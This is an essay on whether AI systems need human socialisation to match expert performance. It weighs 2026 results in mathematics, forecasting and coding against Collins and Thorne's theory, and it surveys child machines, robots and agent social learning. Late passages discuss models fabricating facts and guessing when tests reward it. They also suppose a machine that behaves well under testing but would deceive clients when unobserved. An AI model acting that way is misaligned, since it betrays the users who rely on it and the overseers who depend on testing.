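In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read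 them.

If the agents found the system without help, they did in less than a day what specialists had been working on. If the idea somehow reached Anthropic's search from Copenhagen, the case is closer to Collins's account, in which new science passes between people before anyone publishes it. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which is true, so the case should be treated as weak evidence for either side.

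Forecasting is a cleaner test because the answer does not yet exist when the forecaster gives it. Metaculus runs contests in which people and programs put probabilities on future events. In September AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 in spring 2025.

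FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test that the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them, whereas many tests only check whether the program works. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, does more than anyone asked for or breaks the project's conventions, some of which are probably unwritten. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model. That score cannot be judged by human standards without knowing how often expert programmers' changes would pass, especially those of experts new to the project.

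### Whether the theory had allowed for these successes

A defender of Collins and Thorne could say that these fields are hypernormal, with puzzles already set and methods agreed, and that the theory always allowed for machines doing well in them. This reply is convincing only if someone classified the fields as hypernormal before the machines succeeded. Otherwise, "hypernormal" may come to mean any field in which machines do well.

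Collins and Thorne chose molecular biology as their example. Of these results, only the enzyme system belongs to that field, and its originality is the most disputed.

In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti argue that discovery depends on tacit knowledge, including the memory of failed attempts, which scientists rarely publish and often share only over lunch or a beer. They describe mathematics as an apparent exception because it is among the most formalised and best documented disciplines, though they add that it has tacit knowledge too. This is the nearest thing to a classification of mathematics made before the autumn's results. It is only partly a prediction, because AI systems had already produced solutions to Erdős problems that the paper had to explain.

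*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the problem to be solved in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that people had named this problem more often than any other as the one whose solution by AI would be a warning sign. They chose it because it seemed so hard, although solving it needed only time and resources.

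In most sciences, researchers have to win over doubters, but Lean's checkers accept or reject a mathematical proof regardless of what anyone thinks of its author. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that, eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the questions to ask of any such proof. The community could therefore apply a standard set before the proof appeared.

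People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intend. Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October, the formal statement was not the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. Collins has always stressed this sort of gap between a rule and its application. This problem did not affect the Riemann proof, because people had written and vetted its formal statement beforehand.

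Collins and Thorne also define a hypernormal field as one in which creativity does not limit progress. A better example of this is Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles had completed the original proof in the 1990s, so the route was known and an enormous number of small steps remained. Claude agents finished the translation in eleven days. People commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had no known route. Generations of mathematicians had the time and motive to find one but lacked an idea.

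One could still defend the reply by calling any problem with a checkable answer hypernormal, however much invention it takes. The theory would then have allowed for these results, but Collins and Thorne would have to give up the claim that models lack original thought, because much of human original thought goes into problems with checkable answers.

It would also have to cover forecasting. Questions about elections, wars and prices depend on how people behave, and Collins and Thorne doubted that computers could contribute to sciences closely tied to such behaviour. The Metaculus results show that a machine can anticipate events in a society about as well as professionals without belonging to it. They do not refute Collins and Thorne's doubt about policy, because predicting whether people will obey a lockdown is easier than deciding whether to impose one.

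### What the machines owe to people

Another reply is that the systems depend on human work. The recent record for elliptic curves is a good example. An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 describes an elliptic curve, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One of them is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another. One can reach every such point from the first by drawing more lines and taking mirror images. This curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and nobody knows whether there is an upper limit on the rank.

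Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explains in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The main idea was his, and the result owes more to a long and skilful search than to a new way of thinking about curves.

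The other results also build on earlier work. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The paper on 3-SAT has 92 references. In one of them, from 2024, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski showed that two conjectures, one of them about how hard another puzzle is, cannot both be true, so doubts about assumptions of this type were already in print. At least three other references are about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to logic puzzles.

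Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work. Wiles's approach to Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Ken Ribet's 1986 proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles is still credited with original work. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student by learning every tool that might be useful. If relying on predecessors ruled out original thought, there would be hardly any in mathematics. It is fairer to compare people and AI systems by what they add. By that standard, the chain of theta lifts contributed a lot, unlike the elliptic-curve searches, which added few ideas.

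Wiles worked largely alone for seven years, but he also had help from other people. He had had teachers, and when a referee found a gap in his proof, he repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor. Collins could say that a machine gets the same benefit when an expert works with it. That is a fair description of the Riemann proof, on which Alpöge and Claude worked for months. But it does not fit the search for the 3-SAT algorithm at all, and it poorly describes the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report relayed by Torres.

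People usually still choose the problems that AI systems work on. Choosing well takes judgement, but it doesn't produce the proof. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5 in July, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti ask whether AI can really learn without having experienced failure. In mathematics, a machine can generate its own failures. The agent that worked on Riemann's zeros tried an approach that failed and made use of the failure within one night, and 14 million tokens are enough for many failed attempts. In a laboratory, each failure uses up materials and weeks of work, so a biologist's memory of what went wrong may be much harder to replace.

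Companies publish their successes and may not report their failures, so these cases are a poor guide to how often machines succeed. But one clear success by a machine that has not taken part in society is enough to show that taking part is not a precondition. The 3-SAT algorithm is probably the clearest example. The model that found it had no family, school or apprenticeship, and nobody talked it through the problem.

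All these systems, however, had learned from human text. Their achievements therefore bear on whether a machine must take part in society, but don't show that it can do without society's records. Researchers have successfully trained systems without such records for games such as Go, but no one has done so for research mathematics.

### Work without a clear measure

Much skilled work has no test of success, but each of these cases except the enzyme system has one. The tests are whether a checker accepts the proof, whether the predicted event happens, and whether a maintainer would merge the code.

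Even in mathematics, people want more than a correct proof. They also want to know why the theorem is true and what else the idea can be used for, and there is no agreed way to score such an explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to explaining the ideas in the Riemann proof. Choosing which problems deserve years of effort is equally hard to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked experts which of two AI safety proposals was better, and the best model agreed with the experts less often than other people would have. But the experts may be wrong about which proposal would produce useful results.

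In teaching, management and care, the results may take years to appear and depend on the other people involved. A head teacher whose school improves may have been lucky with the staff, and a counsellor's client may have recovered anyway. Professionals often disagree about who the best among them are. Until they agree on what the best human performance is, nobody can show whether a machine has matched it.

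## Attempts to socialise machines, and whether training on human text counts

The systems that found new proofs in 2026 were trained on an enormous amount of text, but nobody had raised them as people raise children. The idea of raising a machine this way is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to play his imitation game would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and a teacher could then educate it.

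Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Educating a machine would then take about as much work as educating a child. The experimenter would try several child machines and keep the ones that learned well. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and fix it.

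Turing did not think the machine had to share every part of a child's life. It would have no legs, so it could not be sent to fetch coal, and other children would make fun of it at school. He thought education required only two-way communication between teacher and pupil, and cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to comparing language models to Deafblind people such as Keller, because nobody can show that the models have inner lives and relationships, and because the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people. Turing was making a narrower point about teaching. Even so, Keller had a human brain and a devoted teacher, so her case is no evidence that a pupil could learn without a teacher.

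Turing also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because each gives the pupil at most the information in one yes-or-no answer. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, but there are vastly more possible poems than that. A child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would "feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in some language as well. The same reasoning applies to language models. In the first stage of training, the model receives a correction at every word of the text, whereas a person who ranks two answers supplies a single yes-or-no judgement.

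Turing's own trials went badly, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in *Child machines*. He designed a machine with an incomplete program, in which a "pain" signal cancelled tentative instructions and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so a person had to work through the machine's rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned very slowly, and Turing called the result disappointing. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger had more success with a smaller aim. His program at Cambridge simulated a child on a shopping trip. It learned from experience what each shop stocked and next time went directly to the right one, but this was not much like an upbringing.

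### Cog and Kismet

In 1993 Rodney Brooks and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and arms. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues explain that they took people as their model because people are the only systems that everyone accepts as intelligent. "We're building a human being," Brooks told Jackson in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*. According to India Environment Portal's *Little brother's tale*, the group hoped that Cog would eventually develop the intelligence of a two-year-old.

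*Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, describes how Cog learned to reach for things in two steps. It first learned to turn its eyes and head towards an object. It then moved its arm, watched where the hand went, and used what it had learned about aiming its eyes to work out how far it had missed. After a few hours without supervision, it could reach effectively.

Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet, a head with a babyish face, was more sociable. It babbled in turn with people, who picked up its cues and interrupted it less as the exchange went on. It could distinguish praise, prohibition, soothing and calls for attention by tone of voice, and it looked happy or sad accordingly. *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005) lists what the robots learned later. Cog swept its arm across a cluttered scene to find where one object ended and another began,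 and it learned to predict which way an object would roll when tapped. A trainer taught it simple arm movements by touch. Kismet learned to recognise the people it met.

Neither robot came close to a two-year-old. Adams and colleagues described their work on shared attention and understanding other minds as preliminary. Their robots could detect faces and eyes, but the group was still working on eye contact. Years later, Proudfoot wrote that researchers were still far from building a machine with even an infant's social intelligence. She doubts that Kismet really smiled, because it had none of the other behaviour, such as settling back into a chair and sighing, that makes a facial shape an expression of contentment.

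People spoke to the robot Kismet in baby talk and apologised for disturbing it. Kismet could make little use of this babylike treatment, much as human company had not been enough to teach the apes Washoe and Nim a language. This is not evidence against Collins, who never claimed that company was sufficient, or for him, because the robots' ability to learn was so limited that nobody could tell what a better learner would have gained from the same treatment. Language models later became fluent without any baby talk, which suggests that the robots mainly lacked a powerful learning method and enough data, though the two kinds of machine differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

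Collins has suggested bringing a machine up in a family, and one later experiment used recordings of family life. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at times between the ages of six months and two years. The network learned to associate what people said with what the camera was recording at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers tested only 22 words, mostly names of everyday things, which is a very small part of what a child learns at home. But Collins treats consistent naming in the family as the start of a child's idea of truth, and the network did learn some names from a record of family life, although it could not point, ask or answer.

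### How much society experts thought a machine would need

In *The social embedding of intelligence*, Edmonds (2008) thought that a machine would have to live in society to pass a Turing test over any extended time. He proposed that its builders supply only social "hooks" for free will, emotion, empathy and a model of itself, and that the full abilities develop over a long period among people. A hook for empathy might be a tendency to notice signs of distress, and the machine would learn from experience what distresses whom. Edmonds, like Collins, took his lead from how people develop, so his proposal describes a plausible route but does not rule out others. Tests lasting 15 minutes do not refute him, because his claim is about much longer acquaintance.

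The closest thing to an expert poll on this question is a 2011 survey by Baum and two colleagues. Most of the 21 respondents, who had all attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, thought a machine would probably need only a text or voice connection, not a real or virtual body.

Baum expects Collins to disagree, because Collins stresses face-to-face contact. But the question was about bodies, and a machine with only a text connection could still spend years in conversation with the same people. So the answers contradict Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that intelligence needs a body, more clearly than they contradict Collins, who thinks it needs very little of one. The sample of 21 enthusiasts was also small and unrepresentative, although language models have since shown that the enthusiasts were right about fluent writing. In 2020 Baum called for a new survey asking experts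 about Collins's argument. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, but asked mainly when machines would reach various abilities and how dangerous they might be.

### Machines that learn from one another

Researchers have also trained machines among other machines. In 2021 Kamal Ndousse, Natasha Jaques and colleagues put simple programs, called agents, in a grid world where they had to visit several goals in the right order. Some agents already knew the order. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents mostly failed to learn from these experts. When training also required them to predict what they would see next, they learned from the experts and acquired skills that agents trained alone never acquired. Agents trained partly with others and partly alone could use those skills by themselves, and did better than agents trained only alone.

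DeepMind published a similar experiment in a three-dimensional world in 2023. Its agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, and could keep to that order after the expert had left. It could also follow a human player in worlds it had never seen, although DeepMind had trained it without recordings of people. The researchers compared the agent's scores when an expert was present throughout, present for part of the time, and absent. Without an expert, the agent had to find the order by trial and error.

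The expert did help the agent, by supplying the order of the spheres. An agent that could read would have done as well with a note giving that order, just as a written recipe could have saved the explorers Burke and Wills. Learning from others is especially useful when they know something that is hard to find out, and much less useful when the information is available in another form.

In 2024 Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues made a stricter comparison, giving two groups of agents the same total experience. One group trained in generations, each of which could learn from the one before and also explored on its own. This group outperformed the other, whose agents trained for a single lifetime, which shows that passing knowledge on can be worth more than extra practice. The process is a small version of the cultural ratchet that Michael Tomasello describes in people. However, the tasks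 were simple, and nobody compared the agents with the best people.

Machines can also form conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a game in pairs that rewarded them for choosing the same name as their partner. No model could see the whole group, yet the group settled on a shared name, and a small committed minority could later change it. What the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language did was far more impressive, because they started without a language, while the models had already learned from human text what a name was.

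In a 2023 article, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI researchers should make more use of social processes such as competition, imitation and relationships among agents. They think that generating new data is replacing absorbing existing data as the main obstacle to progress, and that these processes can keep producing new data. The experiments support this as a way of improving machines, but they don't show that social life is necessary, because a machine can also generate new data by testing its own ideas, as systems did when they looked for proofs.

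### Whether reading counts as taking part

Most machines that talk well have learned mainly from text. To explain how they learn, Collins distinguishes natural patterns from patterns that people have created. People invented the ten numerals, so a network that sorts handwritten numbers into ten groups has what he calls implicit supervision, even if it seems to learn without a teacher. He quotes Alan Blackwell's remark that "the performance appears human because it is human", which was about image-recognition programs trained on labels that people were paid pennies to supply.

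On Collins's account, a language model learns from society, but it starts late and without the selection that families, schools and scientific groups provide. An eccentric with no standing in any community can be very prominent on the internet. The model calculates from everything it finds there, and the most common statement may not be the one a competent group would accept.

Collins uses a thought experiment to answer people who say that language models go wrong because they are not conscious. In it, a newborn baby can miraculously read, and its only introduction to the world is the whole internet. The baby is conscious, but has no family to name things consistently and nobody to say what is worth reading. Collins argues that it would form no stable picture of the world, so the fault lies in the upbringing, whether or not the learner is conscious.

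The thought experiment separates consciousness from upbringing, but Collins assumes its result. People who disagree online about vaccines and politics still nearly always agree on what to call a rattle, so for most ordinary words, text has the consistency that he thinks a child needs from its parents. He accepts that models learn to write fluent English because nearly everyone they learn from writes fluently. The same reasoning should apply to the huge number of mundane facts on which nearly all writers agree.

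Models may give a clear answer even on a disputed subject. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all answered no. Collins and Thorne attribute this either to a consensus in the published literature or to corrections by the developers. They plan to repeat the question to see whether political pressure in the United States changes the answers.

Collins's preference for a narrower education extends to speech. Collins and Thorne think it dangerous to feed models all kinds of conversation without the boundaries that expert groups maintain. They also see an opportunity for researchers to vary a machine's upbringing in ways that would be unethical with a child.

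The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that started in 2023, is an attempt at something like this. Researchers train language models on no more than about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child meets by the early teens. In the first year, many entrants trained their models on simple text before harder text. The organisers reported that this mostly failed to help, though a few entrants made modest gains. So far, there is little sign that teaching a machine in a childlike order makes it better with language. The contest tested grammar and language understanding, so Collins could still be right about morals or judgement.

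### Correction after the event

Collins sees developers as "surrogate parents" in retrospective socialisation. In one example OpenAI published, an early version of GPT-4 outlined some general steps when asked for help making a bomb, and a later version refused. For an earlier project, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to a company in Kenya, where workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins infers that the workers' basic moral categories must be much the same as those in Western countries.

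Collins regards this as a return to the old style of AI, in which people wrote the rules by hand. That is only partly fair, because the workers supplied examples and judgements, and the network had to learn from these how to treat cases that nobody had labelled. Children also learn partly from correction, as Collins acknowledges in a footnote. He replies that a child who is told off already has some grasp of truth and consistency to build on.

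In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with reasons why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and explains that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Parents also give reasons, so in this respect the constitution is more like an upbringing than ranking two answers is. But a child lives with its parents for years and can see whether they follow their own advice.

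Training on human text does not involve taking part in a group's life. Training on human feedback comes only a little closer to taking part, because a worker in Kenya who labels a passage has no continuing relationship with the model.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans would object to the question itself. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. Such technologies help people use information that other people have gathered. On this view, asking whether a language model has been properly socialised makes no more sense than asking the same about a library. An article in *Scientific American* makes the related point that models often match human answers by correlating words, without access to the world those words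 describe.

The comparison with a library explains well where a model's knowledge comes from. It is less helpful for systems that developers have trained further by trial and reward, because some of these systems have found new algorithms, which a library cannot do. If such a system is still a technology and not an agent, then a technology without any upbringing can match expert performance, which makes it even clearer that socialisation is not necessary for such tasks.

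### Tacit knowledge inside a network

The library comparison also leaves open whether a model stores millions of separate sentences or forms something more general from them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if no one has written the rule into it but some internal state makes it follow the rule. Behaviour that fits the rule is not enough without such a state.

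Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that share a relevant meaning must pass through the same internal mechanism, so that one cause explains all the corresponding outputs. And those inputs must share some internal feature that sends them to this mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding replies that the feature need not be identical in each use. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers and give similar lists to words with similar meanings, which may be enough for the model to process those words in the same way.

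To test for a common mechanism, researchers can change one stored fact and see what else changes. Suppose they alter a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome":

| Prompt after the change | If the model stored each sentence separately | If one mechanism holds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in … | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to … | Paris | Rome |
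| The Brandenburg Gate is in … | Berlin | Berlin |

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues made changes of this kind to GPT-J, an early language model, and the results mostly matched the right-hand column. After they changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some changes did not carry over to rephrased sentences, or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that changes elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored.

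This is good evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat sentences. It also supports Charles Lowney's suggestion that knowledge can be tacit inside a machine. But Davies and Collins mean different things by "tacit". People can easily say where the Eiffel Tower is, so that knowledge is tacit here only in the way the model holds it. Collins is interested in what a group has never put into words, such as how long to go on talking to a mourner. Budding's argument removes one reason to think a network could not hold such knowledge, but it doesn't show that text contains enough of it.

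### What follows if text counts, and if it does not

If learning from text counts as socialisation, every large language model largely meets the requirement. The claim is then only that a machine must get information from people, not necessarily a human upbringing, before it can do what people do. This weaker claim is probably true of speaking English and false of chess.

If training on text does not count as socialisation, the claim is as strong as it was originally, but the achievements of language models, such as the 3-SAT algorithm, are evidence against its boldest version. Success in typed conversation with strangers also weakens the version about social tasks without refuting it, because nobody has shown that a machine can match the best people at consoling or teaching over a long period. The narrow version remains unrefuted for now, because no machine has passed a test as severe as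 Collins wants.

Collins and Thorne take a position in between. They argue that language models succeed because they are closer to society than earlier machines were, and fail because of what is still missing. This is consistent if socialisation comes in degrees. But unless defenders of the view say in advance which abilities text cannot supply, they can attribute any success to more socialisation and any failure to less. Collins's main candidate for such an ability is now a moral sense.

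### Lack of skill and lack of moral sense

Collins argues that human intelligence is collective and therefore depends on morality, because people cannot build knowledge together unless they trust one another to tell the truth. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six of his books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not exist as far as he could tell, and two had titles adapted from books by other people. He concluded that the program did not know what truth was. A referee could not reproduce this result with a later version, but Collins replied that correcting one example would not prove that the general problem was solved.

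*More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which Collins wrote with Thorne and two others, develops the point. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they think people acquire not only a moral compass but also a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. A language model instead has a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not it has a reliable basis.

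In 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues offered a simpler explanation for that tendency, arguing that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns an average of a quarter of a mark and "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost a third of a mark, a blind guess would average 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0, the same as "I don't know". On this account, developers need to mark answers differently rather than socialise the machine.

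Knowing how sure to be is also a measurable skill. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80 per cent probability, about 80 should happen. Programs have matched professional forecasters in contests that reward this skill, so at least in forecasting they have learned when to be uncertain without schooling. Inventing a book title is a failure of the same skill, and it makes the machine worse at its task whether or not one calls it a moral failure.

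A full moral sense is different, because it concerns what a machine will do when honesty is against its interests and nobody is checking. A machine can know what people consider right and still not act on it, just as people often fail to act on what they know is right. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this distinction and points out that an AI doesn't become drunk by imitating a drunk person. A machine's correct answer to an ethical question may therefore reveal very little about how it will behave.

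The supplement also rejects Collins's remedy. It argues that kindness and lectures work on children because human brains already have a complex set of drives, and that an AI in a kindergarten would respond differently. It cites the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed even with humans. Collins concedes that a family upbringing might not give a machine morals, but finds it hard to see what else could. Both sides thus doubt that today's corrections produce a reliable conscience. Neither has direct evidence of what an upbringing would do, because nobody has given one to a machine that could learn from it.

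How much this matters for performance depends on the task. A checker can go through every step of a proof, so the character of the system that wrote it doesn't matter. A person who takes financial advice usually can't check it, and relies on the adviser not to exploit their ignorance. If a machine gives excellent advice in tests but would deceive a client when it had something to gain, it doesn't match the best human advisers, even if it knows more about pensions than they do.
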